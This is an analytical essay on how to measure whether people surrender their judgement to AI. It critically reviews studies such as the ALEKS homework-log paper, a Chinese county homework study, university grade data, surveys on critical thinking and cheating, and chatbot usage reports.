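Because so much depends on the errors people catch, planting errors in everyday work would be valuable, but people might act on them. A lawyer who missed a planted error could file it in court. Warning people about the errors would probably make them check more than usual, while keeping quiet would mean deceiving them.

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) planted bugs, with ethics approval, in AI-written code in an introductory programming course at the University of Auckland and analysed the work of 917 students. When the AI wrote code that would have passed the course's tests, their system tried to replace it with a version that ran but contained a small bug. Students were warned in the instructions that the AI was likely to make mistakes and that they should read its code carefully, and when they ran the code, they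 saw which test had failed. This gave them practice in repairing code, but the study can't show how many would have noticed the bugs unprompted.

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students designing their own chatbots sometimes got fluent but false replies. Nothing on the screen showed that the system was producing these deliberately, and students couldn't turn them off. This is closer to ordinary use, but it meant misleading children. The system produced false replies only when it rated a student's chatbot settings low, so students with weaker designs could see more errors. That would make it hard to compare how well different students caught them.

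Airport security may offer a better model. Some baggage scanners occasionally add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag, then tell the screener that it was a test. Screeners know that these tests happen but not when. An employer could get workers' consent well in advance, plant an error in one AI answer in a hundred, and step in to correct any missed error before the worker acted on it. Someone who consulted the AI 20 times a day would meet about one planted error a week, so 1,000 workers would meet about 4,000 in four weeks. Knowing about the tests might still make these workers more careful than other people.

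Researchers can also study errors that AI makes on its own. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked for references to non-existent publications among 111 million references in scientific papers. They counted only the excess over the rate before chatbots, which they estimated at 146,932 for 2025. Some of these may not come from careless use of AI. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that a similar study in *The Lancet* also considered deliberate manipulation and paper mills, businesses that produce fake research papers.

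More importantly, the estimate covers only errors that authors failed to remove. They would have caught about a quarter if AI had given them 200,000 false references that year, and 95 percent if it had given them 3 million. Without knowing how many false references AI gave them, nobody can use the estimate to calculate how often authors check.

### Group averages and individuals

Data on whole populations often consist of averages for groups, such as schools or countries. Inferring what individuals did from such averages is called the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in his 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and Behavior of Individuals*. In the 1930 US census, native-born people were slightly more likely to be able to read than immigrants, with a correlation of 0.118 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across states, the correlation was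 −0.526, so states with more native-born residents had lower literacy, because immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high.

The same thing could happen with AI. A school's average homework time and average exam score could both fall, even if the students who saved time weren't the ones who learned less. Suppose half the students use AI, cut their homework time in half and still score 70 on the exam because they already knew the material. Their teacher sees excellent homework and speeds up the lessons, and the other half, who do all their own work, fall from 70 to 60. Across the school, homework time would drop by 25 percent and the average score would drop from 70 to 65.

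To avoid this mistake, researchers need to link each person's use of AI to the same person's later results. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* acknowledges that its data don't allow this. Zhao and colleagues came closer. They found more non-existent references in scientific fields where AI-assisted writing seemed more common, with a correlation of 0.441, and found the same relationship among individual papers. That makes it less likely that the pattern is only a difference between fields, but it doesn't show what any author did with an AI's suggestions.

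### What would count for and against the claim

Researchers should decide what would count as evidence before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone convinced that surrender is widespread could interpret less time on a task as copying and more time as a sign that people have forgotten how to do it.

| Measurement | Would support the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in everyday work | People catch far fewer than they do when warned, and the shortfall grows between two dates | People catch nearly as many as when warned |
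| Higher stakes | People hardly check more | People check much more |
| Unaided performance | Heavy users fall behind light users who started level, mainly on skills AI exercises for them | Heavy users keep up for a year or more |
| Time saved | People do less thinking overall | People spend it on harder thinking |

A high rate of catching the AI's errors would count against the claim that cognitive surrender is widespread only if people also accepted most of the AI's correct answers, since someone who rejects every answer will catch every error.

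Researchers would have to follow more than one task to find out what people do with the time they save. A programmer who used to spend two hours writing a piece of code might now get it from an AI in ten minutes and spend the rest of the time on a design problem she used to neglect. Her time on the coding task would fall just as it would if she had surrendered her thinking to the AI, but she might be thinking harder than before.

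Stable unaided performance would count against the erosion claim, but not necessarily the prevalence claim, because people can surrender often without losing skills.

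## Ten years of student mathematics logs

Sina Rismanchian, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, wrote *Faster Completion, Less Learning* with four researchers at McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns the platform they studied. The platform's logs show that older students changed how they handle certain homework problems once chatbots could solve them. It is much less certain that students learned less as a result. The paper cites the logs as evidence of cognitive surrender at population scale, but they can't show whether students surrendered their thinking or knowingly copied answers.

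### Word problems and graph problems

The platform, ALEKS, teaches and tests mathematics online. More than four million students use it each year. *An Evaluation of a Placement Assessment for an Adaptive Learning System*, by Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues, describes mathematics courses that run from second grade to college precalculus. ALEKS is adaptive, meaning it estimates from a student's answers which topics she has mastered and uses the estimate to choose what comes next. After chatbots appeared, McGraw Hill didn't add an AI tutor, new hints or suggested solutions to the lessons or the placement test, so a change in students' behaviour is unlikely to come from new help inside the software.

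Rismanchian and colleagues used three datasets. The one covering the longest period has 3.2 million records of students learning a topic, from Grade 5 (ages ten and eleven) to College Algebra, between the third quarters of 2015 and 2025. The second has 12.2 million response times from ALEKS PPL, a placement test that more than 400 American colleges use to decide which mathematics course a new student can take. The third is a far smaller set of right and wrong answers from the same test.

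None of these records shows whether a student used AI, so the researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A word problem, like the one about blending coffee, is all text, so a student can get the answer from a chatbot within seconds. For a graph problem in ALEKS, the student has to read a plot on the screen and move parts of it with a mouse, and chatbots in 2023 could do little to help with that. If AI was the cause, students should have got faster only at word problems.

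One author sorted 100 randomly chosen problems by hand into word problems, graph problems and others. A language model given the same task put 86 of them in the same categories, so the researchers used it to sort the rest, and they left out the "others". Some problems must have ended up in the wrong group, but such mistakes normally make two groups look more alike than they are, so they would tend to hide an effect of AI rather than create one.

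### The equation

The main analysis is a regression, a method for splitting differences in an outcome among several possible sources. Here the outcome is study time:

*Ȳ(j,q) = δ(j) + τ(q) + β × AISusceptible(j) × TimeAfter(q) + u(j,q)*

- *Ȳ(j,q)* is the average logarithm of the time students spent on topic *j* in calendar quarter *q*. With logarithms, the equation tracks percentage changes instead of seconds.
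- *δ(j)* is a fixed amount for each topic, which allows for some topics always taking longer than others.
- *τ(q)* is a fixed amount for each quarter. It takes out anything that sped up or slowed down all topics together, such as the pandemic or a redesign of the site.
- *AISusceptible(j)* is 1 for a word problem and 0 for a graph problem.
- *TimeAfter(q)* is 0 until the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out, and then counts up by one each quarter, reaching 11 in the third quarter of 2025.
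- *β* is what the researchers wanted to know: how much word problems sped up or slowed down each quarter after ChatGPT, compared with graph problems.
- *u(j,q)* is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

For College Algebra, *β* was −0.0284, so the relative time on word problems fell by about 2.8 percent each quarter (a factor of 0.972). Eleven such falls leave 73.1 percent of the original relative time, which gives the headline figure of a 26.9 percent fall.

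| Level | Learning records | Change in relative time after 11 quarters | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 | 277,900 | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | 761,190 | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | 923,604 | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | 1,235,109 | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

The time students spent on graph problems stayed about the same throughout. Grade 5 showed no detectable change, but its interval includes a fall almost as large as the one in middle school. The jump between middle school and high school, however, is too big to be chance. Older students do more of their work alone and have freer access to chatbots.

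These percentages describe the end of a sloping trend line. When the researchers fitted a single drop after ChatGPT instead of a slope, they got 10.0 percent for college and 13.9 percent for high school. Those figures better approximate how much faster students were on average between 2023 and 2025.

Time on ALEKS is also a rough measure of work. *Students' patterns of interaction with a mathematics intelligent tutor* (2016) points out that the total includes time when a student is logged in but idle, and its preliminary analysis found no correlation between total time and final exam marks. Idle time probably affects word problems and graph problems about equally, though, so it is more likely to add noise to the comparison than to bias it.

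### How few attempts could produce the average

A minority of attempts could have produced the 26.9 percent fall in the time college students spent on word problems, so it doesn't necessarily mean students in general spent about a quarter less time on them.

Suppose some attempts took 90 percent less time because the student pasted in the problem, and the rest took as long as before. Cutting a time to a tenth lowers its natural logarithm by 2.303. The average logarithm for college fell by 0.313 over the eleven quarters. Dividing 0.313 by 2.303 gives 0.136, so about 14 percent of attempts would be enough to produce that drop. Other combinations of the share of attempts and the time saved fit equally well.

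| Attempts that got faster | Time saved on each | Total study time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 90% | 12% |
| 19% | 80% | 16% |
| 45% | 50% | 23% |
| All | 27% | 27% |

The last column assumes that all attempts used to take the same time. It shows how much it matters that logarithms give a few drastic changes more weight than an ordinary average would. If the ordinary average had fallen by 26.9 percent, about 30 percent of attempts would have had to take 90 percent less time to explain it.

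So the average doesn't show that most students surrendered, or even that most used AI. Because the data measure attempts rather than students, the top row could mean that one student in seven pasted in every word problem, or that every student pasted in one problem in seven.

The researchers seem to favour something like the top row. According to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*, a column by the education reporter Jill Barshay, they believe that some students who spend only seconds on a word problem are pulling the averages down. They could probably have checked this, because they had times for individual attempts. They had repeated the college analysis on 1.23 million of these attempts to test their method, and got almost the same answer, a fall of 27.2 percent. A chart of those times before and after ChatGPT might have shown a new cluster of attempts too short for anyone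 to have read the problem, but the paper doesn't include one.

The difference matters to schools. LA School Report describes teachers across the United States cutting back on homework or dropping it, and cites the ALEKS study as a sign that their fears are valid. If the top row is right, students still did 86 percent of the word problems at their old pace, and cutting homework would take useful practice away from those students.

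### With and without a supervisor

If students got faster at word problems for a reason unrelated to AI, such as better teaching, they should also have been faster in supervised tests. Colleges give the ALEKS placement test supervised in a test centre or unsupervised remotely, and the researchers ran the same regression on each.

The relative time on word problems fell by 11.6 percent over eleven quarters in unsupervised tests, but the estimated change in supervised tests was almost exactly zero, with an interval from −3.0 to +3.1 percent. This is the most convincing result in the paper, because it rests on millions of responses and because a real improvement in students' algebra would probably have shown up in supervised tests too.

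The researchers then looked at whether students got the problems right. The placement test chooses most questions based on the student's earlier answers, so a change in who gets which question could look like a change in ability. The researchers therefore used only the "extra" questions, one in 30, which the software assigns independently of those answers. This made the comparison fairer but left just 6,698 supervised responses and 3,223 unsupervised ones. Most came from a second sitting, since colleges usually let students take the test once, practise on ALEKS and try again.

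The equation for these answers has the same right-hand side, but the left-hand side is the log odds of a correct answer. In supervised tests, the odds of answering word problems correctly fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems over eleven quarters (p = 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about one time in 27). In unsupervised tests, these relative odds rose by 85 percent (p = 0.021).

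If 60 percent of students used to get a problem right, the odds of a correct answer were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Cutting those odds by a quarter gives 1.125, which means 53 percent of students get it right (1.125 ÷ 2.125), a fall of about seven percentage points.

| Used to answer correctly | After the supervised change | After the unsupervised change |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 55% |
| 60% | 53% | 74% |
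| 80% | 75% | 88% |

The supervised result is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from a 2 percent to a 44 percent fall in the odds of a correct answer. If 60 percent of students used to get a problem right, the new figure could be anywhere from 46 percent to just under 60 percent.

FutureEd reports that correct answers on supervised word problems fell from about 80 percent to about 60, and calls this a reduction of roughly 25 percent in the odds. But a fall from 80 to 60 percent would cut the odds by more than 60 percent, while a 25 percent cut in the odds would take 80 percent only to 75. The column also implies that the same students did well in unsupervised practice and then badly "on those same kinds of problems" under supervision, but the learning records and the test results come from different groups of students.

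### How well the numbers hold up

The paper's appendix contains ten sets of checks. The results held up in many routine ones, barely changing when the researchers left out the pandemic quarters or the last quarter. Moving ChatGPT's assumed starting date later by up to three quarters made the estimated slopes up to about 30 percent steeper.

Before ChatGPT, college and high school students were getting slightly slower at word problems each quarter relative to graph problems, the opposite of the later change. Assuming that trend would have continued without AI, the estimated effect of AI rises from the headline figures to 35.8 percent for college and 37.0 percent for high school. The researchers lead with the smaller figures and admit that extending the old trend is a strong assumption, because it looks partly cyclical.

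The choice of a straight line is also open to question. A curve fits the college and high school times better and implies that each fell by about 42 percent. But it also implies that students first got slower at word problems for about a year after ChatGPT came out, which makes little sense if AI was the cause. An S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when people adopt a new technology, gives falls of 27.1 and 30.4 percent, almost the same as the straight line. All three shapes support the conclusion that students sped up, and the straight line is reasonable.

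One check on the time results failed. The wild cluster bootstrap, a resampling method, gave p-values of about 1.0 for the college and high school study times and 0.496 for the unsupervised test times, where other methods gave less than 0.001. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that the method broke down because the topic and quarter terms left it almost nothing to resample. Their explanation is strange, because a term that is the same for every topic in a quarter can't absorb a difference between two kinds of topic. Even so, a p-value of 1.0 beside three results below 0.001 looks more like a fault in the calculation than evidence that nothing happened. Someone outside the team should rerun the check with the anonymized data, which the researchers offer on request.

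An outside check would also help address possible conflicts of interest, since four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill and Rismanchian has been an intern there. It isn't obvious which result would suit the company. A publisher gains little from news that students learn less on its platform, but it might gain from new demand for supervised tests and for problems that chatbots can't easily solve.

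The result about correct answers is the least certain. To see how easily chance could produce it, the researchers shuffled the "word" and "graph" labels among the 66 test problems 1,000 times. The shuffled labels gave a slope at least as steep as the real one 5.6 percent of the time, or 2.7 percent when they were shuffled only among problems of similar difficulty. By convention, researchers look for a figure below 5 percent. Only the second figure meets that threshold, but both are modest evidence of about the same strength.

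The paper treats this result as one of its main causal claims, partly because supervised scores on the two kinds of problem showed no sign of diverging before ChatGPT. But these records begin only in the third quarter of 2020 and average about 300 responses a quarter. Ten quarters of such data are probably too few to reveal a divergence as gradual as the later one. The researchers also report tests with false starting dates in 2018, 2019, 2020 and 2021. Because these records start in 2020, the 2018 and 2019 tests both fit a single straight line to all the early data, so they are the same test.

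### What else could have lowered supervised scores

Rismanchian and colleagues put most weight on the finding that students did worse at word problems when supervised and better when not. They argue that no change in the platform, the students or the curriculum could explain both results. The two estimates are about three standard errors apart, so the contrast between them is stronger evidence than either estimate alone.

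The unsupervised rise and the supervised fall may have had separate causes. Some students surely used AI during unsupervised tests, and that is enough to explain the rise of 85 percent. The supervised fall could have happened because new students had become weaker readers. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, so weaker readers would have done worse on word problems in particular, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. Stable scores on graph problems rule out a general decline in mathematics but not a decline in reading.

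A decline in reading doesn't fully fit the results either. Weaker readers would probably take longer over word problems, but the supervised times didn't change. Excluding the pandemic quarters also barely changed the estimate. AI use during practice remains the more natural explanation, especially since students were spending less time on word problems, but the evidence for it is indirect and depends on a few thousand answers.

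Even if AI was the cause, students who got through a topic by copying and pasting may never have learned it. That is a serious failure for a mathematics course, but it differs from the loss of existing skills that people fear in adults.

### Copying and surrender

The paper's evidence fits deliberate copying at least as well as surrender. A student who asks a chatbot for answers during an unsupervised placement test knows what he is doing, and he stops when someone is watching because he might get caught. A student who has surrendered, in the sense of losing track of whose judgement he is using, would have no obvious reason to stop under supervision. But a supervisor also removes the chatbot, so supervised results would look the same in both cases.

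Rismanchian and colleagues come close to this view. They note that the pattern by age matches what researchers had found about cheating before chatbots existed, and they suggest that AI reduced the effort that cheating takes without changing the reasons for it. But they avoid calling all of this behaviour cheating, since much of it happened during practice. They advise setting problems that AI can't easily do, which would discourage both copying and surrender.

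The distinction may matter little for learning, because a student gets no practice from copying an answer, whatever he believed about it. But it matters a good deal for whether the findings from the logs apply to other people. Rismanchian told FutureEd that "this cognitive surrender might be going on in writing, science, everything". If students were surrendering without noticing, a doctor or an accountant could well do the same. There is less reason to think so if the students were dodging homework, since adults don't usually ask a chatbot for an answer they have no use for.

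Newer models can read graphs, so students may speed up at both kinds of problem, which would shrink the gap between the two even if students are relying on AI more than before. Comparing supervised with unsupervised tests should remain useful for longer.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, counts ALEKS as one of only two platforms reviewed that have a large number of users and measure what they learned. The other hosts programming contests. Fan still concludes that none of the findings "licenses a population-scale claim in either direction", because large data sets don't record learning. That reason doesn't apply to ALEKS, which by Fan's own account does record it. Fan's narrower objection, that no study reviewed there links a large number of people's use of ordinary chatbots to the same people's later performance without them, is more convincing.

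### Homework times in a Chinese county

The nearest thing to such a link comes from China, where Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county for up to 30 months. Students collect and submit weekly homework through a digital system that records when they do each. The local education bureau supplied these records and marks from monthly closed-book exams. In a June 2025 survey, students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80 percent had used it by then.

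Strömberg and colleagues compared students' results before and after they started using AI with the results of students who never did. The two groups were almost identical before adoption. About six months after adoption, AI users' time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45 and their homework marks had risen by 18 percent, but their exam marks had fallen by 20 percent. Students who had used AI for at least two years scored 18 percent lower in the college entrance exam and 24 percent lower in the high-school entrance exam.

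Homework time fell by about 30 percent, close to the college figure from ALEKS. Students without AI almost never averaged less than 50 minutes, so the researchers counted AI users who did as outsourcing their homework. That was 58 percent of users overall and 81 percent of those who had used AI for more than five months. The fall in this county therefore came mostly from a majority of users. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who spent the same time. The homework times are monthly averages across subjects, so a student who averages 45 minutes may be rushing all his homework, or doing most of it properly and pasting in the rest.

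A widely shared essay, *the 50 percent problem*, takes its title from the claim that about half of all students had "fully" outsourced their homework. In the study, 50 percent is the share of AI users who averaged under 45 minutes after more than five months. About 80 percent of students used AI at all, so the share of all students can't have been much above 40 percent. The essay is more careful about the study's charts, which some readers took as a sign that AI users who worked for a very long time did especially well. Strömberg told the essay's author that only 20 AI users had ever averaged as much as 75 minutes, each for a single month.

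The 20 percent fall equals 1.4 standard deviations in students' average marks. Gabriel Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls this extraordinarily large, comparing it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from a leading trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. It looks so large partly because averages across subjects vary less than marks in one subject. In mathematics alone, the fall was 0.84 standard deviations. The loss is still surprising, because students saved only 5 to 6 percent of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students learn more per hour from homework than from other study, and that these students probably outsourced other schoolwork too. Both explanations are plausible, but the study didn't measure either.

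Demombynes also asks whether something else could have made students both turn to AI and do worse in exams, such as a parent moving away for work. Many Chinese parents do this, and the children they leave behind tend to get lower marks. The researchers answer that a fall of more than 20 percent within six months was almost unknown among students not using AI, happening to only five of them. Such shocks are therefore very unlikely to explain the whole loss, though they could explain some of it. The dates when students began using AI are another weakness. Teachers told students to look up when they had registered for their AI tools, but nobody checked that they did.

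In the study, marks fell by 5 percent among students who reported using AI for up to an hour a week and by 30 percent among those who reported five hours or more. The loss five months after adoption shrank from about 25 percent in early 2023 to 16 percent in June 2025. It should have grown if students were simply giving up more and more of their thinking, so some of them, or their teachers, seem to have adapted.

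### University courses

Smaller university studies have looked for the same split between homework and exams. *Argus* (2026) scored homework for signs of AI use and compared the scores with the same students' exam marks. In spring 2020, before ChatGPT, the correlation was weakly positive at 0.16. In spring 2026 it was about −0.52 for both midterms and −0.31 for the final, so students whose homework looked most like AI's tended to do worst. AI use may have left them unprepared, or students who were already struggling may have turned to AI.

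*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence. Homework marks predicted midterm marks fairly well in Business Calculus, with a correlation of about 0.50, but poorly in Calculus III, at 0.19 to 0.29. The paper concludes that AI has broken the link in conceptual courses. But it compares two different courses, both after chatbots arrived, and the link may always have been weaker in the harder one.

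An economics professor at Brown University set a take-home midterm in spring 2026, saw unusually high marks and made the final a supervised exam. The average for the 59 students fell from 95.7 to 48.8. According to *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), students' midterm and final marks were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. That would happen if many midterm answers weren't the students' own work, or if the final tested quite different skills. The marks can't show which explanation is true or which students, if any, used AI.

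The largest university study, *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found little change across 138,386 students and 72,730 course offerings from 2016 to 2025. The study compared courses where AI could do much of the assessed work with courses where it couldn't. If students were getting high grades for work they hadn't understood, grades in the first group should have risen, and test scores from before college should have predicted those grades less well. The effects on grades were small and depended on how the researchers adjusted for the pandemic, and the link between grades and earlier test scores hadn't detectably weakened.

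Course grades are an imprecise measure of learning, since professors can grade more strictly or shift marks from essays to exams. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that instructors had been making courses less exposed to AI since before ChatGPT. Students could therefore be learning less without any change in their grades. But if AI had been doing most of the assessed work in the exposed courses, grades there should have become worse at distinguishing strong students from weak ones, and in these records they didn't.

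## What surveys, chat records and published text show

Homework times and exam marks cover only students. To study other people too, researchers have asked people how they use AI, sorted the messages they send to chatbots, and searched their writing and speech for words that chatbots use unusually often. To estimate how common surrender is in the population, a survey can ask how many tasks people do with AI and how often they accept its answers without examining them, but the results are accurate only if people notice what they do and are willing to admit it. Chat records help only with the number of tasks, and only partly, because they leave out the tasks people do without AI. Published text gives at best a minimum for how much of some kinds of writing was produced or edited with AI.

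### What people report about their own thinking

In the best-known survey, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers to describe real tasks they had done with generative AI. All of them used it at work at least once a week. The workers gave 936 examples and said they had thought critically in about six in ten. They also tended to say that thinking took less effort than it would have without AI. They reported less effort in understanding the material in 79 percent of examples, but less effort in evaluating it in only 55 percent.

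Most surveys ask how people behave in general. Questions about single tasks give a better estimate of the share of answers that people adopt without examining them. But the workers didn't necessarily surrender on the four tasks in ten where they reported no critical thinking. Someone who has a chatbot reword an invitation may read it, like it and send it without doing anything she would call critical thinking. The workers also chose their own examples, and may have been more likely to remember tasks on which they had been careful.

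Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own skills reported more. This fits Shaw and Nave's finding about trust, but the survey didn't establish whether the AI's output was right. People may have thought less critically about tasks that AI does well, which would be sensible. If surrender means adopting an AI's judgement without noticing, as Nave has described it, the people who surrendered most completely couldn't have reported it.

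Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) is often cited as evidence that AI use erodes critical thinking. Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that those who used AI tools more tended to have lower critical-thinking scores. The correlation was −0.68, which means that differences in AI use could statistically account for almost half the variation in scores (0.68² ≈ 0.46). Psychologists rarely find so strong a link between a habit and an ability. Self-image may explain part of it, since people who take pride in thinking independently may understate their AI use and overstate their critical thinking.

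The correlation also doesn't show which came first. People who find it hard to weigh evidence may turn to AI for help, or something else, such as age, may affect both. Gerlich's youngest participants used AI most and had the lowest scores. A researcher can adjust for age, but not for differences that nobody measured, such as how much thinking a person's job demands.

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate method in *Thinking Less, Trusting More* but faced the same difficulty. They asked 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities how much they reflected on their own understanding, wanted to know why things work, and questioned evidence. Students who trusted AI and used it routinely reported doing less of all three. Those with more AI experience were no less prone to this pattern, and those who were keen on technology and confident with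 computers were more prone to it.

The researchers assumed, based on theory, that trust affects AI use and that AI use affects thinking habits, then used the survey answers to estimate how strong each link was. This analysis can't show whether they had the directions right. Students who never cared why a method works may use AI to avoid finding out. Choudhuri and colleagues suspect a cycle in which AI use weakens thinking habits and weaker habits lead to more AI use. Testing that would require surveying the same students at least twice.

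In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) found that people who used AI more often tended to score higher on a self-report questionnaire about thinking critically when using it. The 13-item questionnaire, developed over six studies with 1,341 participants, covers whether people check what AI tells them, want to understand how it works, and reflect on the consequences of relying on it. This finding is compatible with the student survey, because a student can check a chatbot's facts carefully and still think less about the course.

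Lau and colleagues also found that, in a fact-checking task with a chatbot, people with higher questionnaire scores used more ways of checking and were better at judging what was true. Repeating the questionnaire with representative samples could therefore show whether people are becoming less careful. But a score describes a tendency, so it doesn't show what percentage of answers a person checks.

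### Students who deny using AI

Surveys in American high schools have found little change in cheating since ChatGPT came out. *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) compared anonymous answers from three schools before and after the release and found relatively stable rates. *Cheating in the second year of generative AI chatbots* (2026) reached the same conclusion from 4,354 students at six schools, about a year and a half after the release. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Education, the researchers Denise Pope and Victor Lee said the questions describe specific acts, such as copying material word for word, instead of asking students whether they cheat. Students have an obvious reason to hide some uses of AI, but Pope found them "surprisingly honest", though she thought they might underreport how often they did these things.

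If students who used to copy from a friend now copy from a chatbot, the amount of cheating stays the same. Surrender could also grow without any cheating, because a student who asks a chatbot to explain a topic and believes every word has broken no rule. The later survey also describes student life in about 2024. *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026) describes a more recent Pew Research Center survey, in which 54 percent of American teenagers said they used chatbots for schoolwork and 10 percent said they relied on them for most or all of it. Nearly 60 percent said students at their school used chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often.

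Survey answers about other people's AI use are easy to misread. The Hechinger Report describes a survey at the University of Chicago in which 60 percent of 338 undergraduates said they used AI, but 90 percent thought the average student did. These figures are compatible, because if 60 percent of students use AI, the typical student does. Students may still be misreporting their own use, as The Hechinger Report suggests. Similarly, one pupil who pastes in every essay can lead a whole class to say that cheating is common.

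Politis' *AI Cheating Rises Among Students as Universities Struggle to Adapt* reports on a study of nearly 96,000 university students. About four in ten used AI at least monthly, and the study estimated that about one in ten cheat with it. The Star's *'Very serious': Researchers sound alarm over AI misuse at university* (2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that science and technology students were less likely to cheat this way, or less likely to admit it.

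Researchers can make it easier for students to admit cheating with AI. In a list experiment, half the students see four harmless activities and say how many they have done, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus "used AI to cheat". If the first group averages 2.1 activities and the second 2.4, about 30 percent have cheated with AI, and no individual has had to confess. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites surveys designed to reduce the pressure to give a respectable answer, which put the share of college students who cheat with AI at 20 to 34 percent. It is unclear whether those students cheated once or all the time.

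For *Artificial Integrity* (2026), Rismanchian, Pritchard and three colleagues examined student work for what they called concerning AI use, in which a chatbot does most of the work and the student contributes little or nothing. *Measuring Students' Use of AI in Short Answer Questions*, which seems to be an early account of the same project, describes their method. Undergraduates took an online course on intellectual virtues and learned only afterwards that the researchers were interested in their use of AI. Some answers contained signs that a student had copied the question into a chatbot, and others contained formatting code that appears when someone pastes text from one. The researchers also looked at completion times and read a sample of the answers.

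| What the researchers estimated | Among whom | Share of students |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating with AI | Nearly 96,000 university students | About 10% |
| Cheating with AI, using more protective questions | College students in smaller surveys | 20–34% |
| Concerning AI use at least once | 81 undergraduates | 41–70% |
| Heavy reliance on AI for all written assignments | 70 undergraduates | 20% |

The last two rows come from *Artificial Integrity*. The range in the third row depends on which signs of AI use are counted. The 20 percent comes from *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, which gives its sample as 70 students, though the abstract of an earlier version gives 81. Twenty percent of 70 is only 14 people, so the true figure for similar students could easily be from 12 to 31 percent.

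All four rows count students, whereas the population rate counts tasks. In the early account, the two clearest signs appeared in the work of 18 of 79 students (23 percent) but in only 27 of 507 answers (5 percent). The researchers must have missed some AI-written answers, partly because they checked only four questions for one of the signs. Still, the share of people who ever do something can be several times the share of tasks on which they do it.

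More than half of the students whose coursework showed clear signs of AI use denied using it. If people in other surveys lie as often, direct questions miss over half of AI use. Anonymous surveys probably miss less, since a student who cheated has less to fear from an anonymous form than from a researcher who has read his coursework. But *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of how students write, points out that some people also hide their use of AI to seem competent.

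A student who lies about using a chatbot knows that he used one, so, like the ALEKS students, he may have been copying deliberately rather than surrendering.

### Where a chat record stops

Companies that run chatbots can study how people use them by analyzing the messages. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes a study in which OpenAI researchers and the Harvard economist David Deming analyzed 1.5 million conversations. Harvard gives the sample as about 1.1 million, from May 2024 to June 2025. Software classified 49 percent of messages as "asking", which means seeking information or advice, and 40 percent as "doing", which means getting ChatGPT to produce something. The other 11 percent were "expressing", such as personal reflection or play. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 56 percent of work messages were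 "doing". A later report, OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, found that people were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it.

None of these categories corresponds to surrender. An "asking" message can involve surrender, as when someone asks whether a mole looks dangerous and believes the reply, while a "doing" message can involve only offloading, as when someone has ChatGPT put ten dates in order and then looks over the list.

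A chat record also ends before the user decides what to do with the answer. If an accountant asks for a spreadsheet formula, gets one and closes the window, the record is the same whether she then tests it against last year's figures or pastes it straight into a client's accounts. Her silence doesn't show that she accepted the formula, although a reply such as "that can't be right" would have shown that she had examined it. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had been unable to see the effects of its chatbot, Claude, outside users' sessions. In April it launched a survey to help fill the gap, but a survey again relies on what people say about themselves.

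Requests are more revealing when a chatbot is trying to teach. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 500 conversations between students and AI tools. When the AI offered guidance instead of an answer, students ignored it in 49.0 percent of cases, rephrased the question to get round it in 20.8 percent and directly asked for the answer in 18.3 percent. When they had assessments to do, they became more interested in getting answers and less interested in exploring the subject. A student who refuses a hint evidently doesn't want to work the problem out. Such refusals are better evidence of surrender than a count of requests, though the student could still check the answer.

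### Whether people are delegating more

Anthropic classifies a conversation with Claude as "directive" when the user hands over a complete task. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025, the share of such conversations had risen from 27 to 39 percent, which the company took as a sign that users were giving Claude more autonomy. But Anthropic (2026) reported that by November 2025, "automated" use, a broader category that includes directive conversations, had fallen by 4 percentage points to 45 percent. "Augmented" use, in which the person and Claude collaborate, had risen by 5 points to 52 percent. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), based on one week in February, found another small rise in augmented use, to 53 percent according to PPC Land.

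The share of delegation on Claude has risen and then fallen. Anthropic changed the product during this time, adding file creation and a persistent memory, and the mix of users may have changed too. Augmentation can also involve surrender, since it includes conversations in which people ask Claude to explain something and they may believe everything it tells them, while a programmer who delegates a whole function may test it thoroughly.

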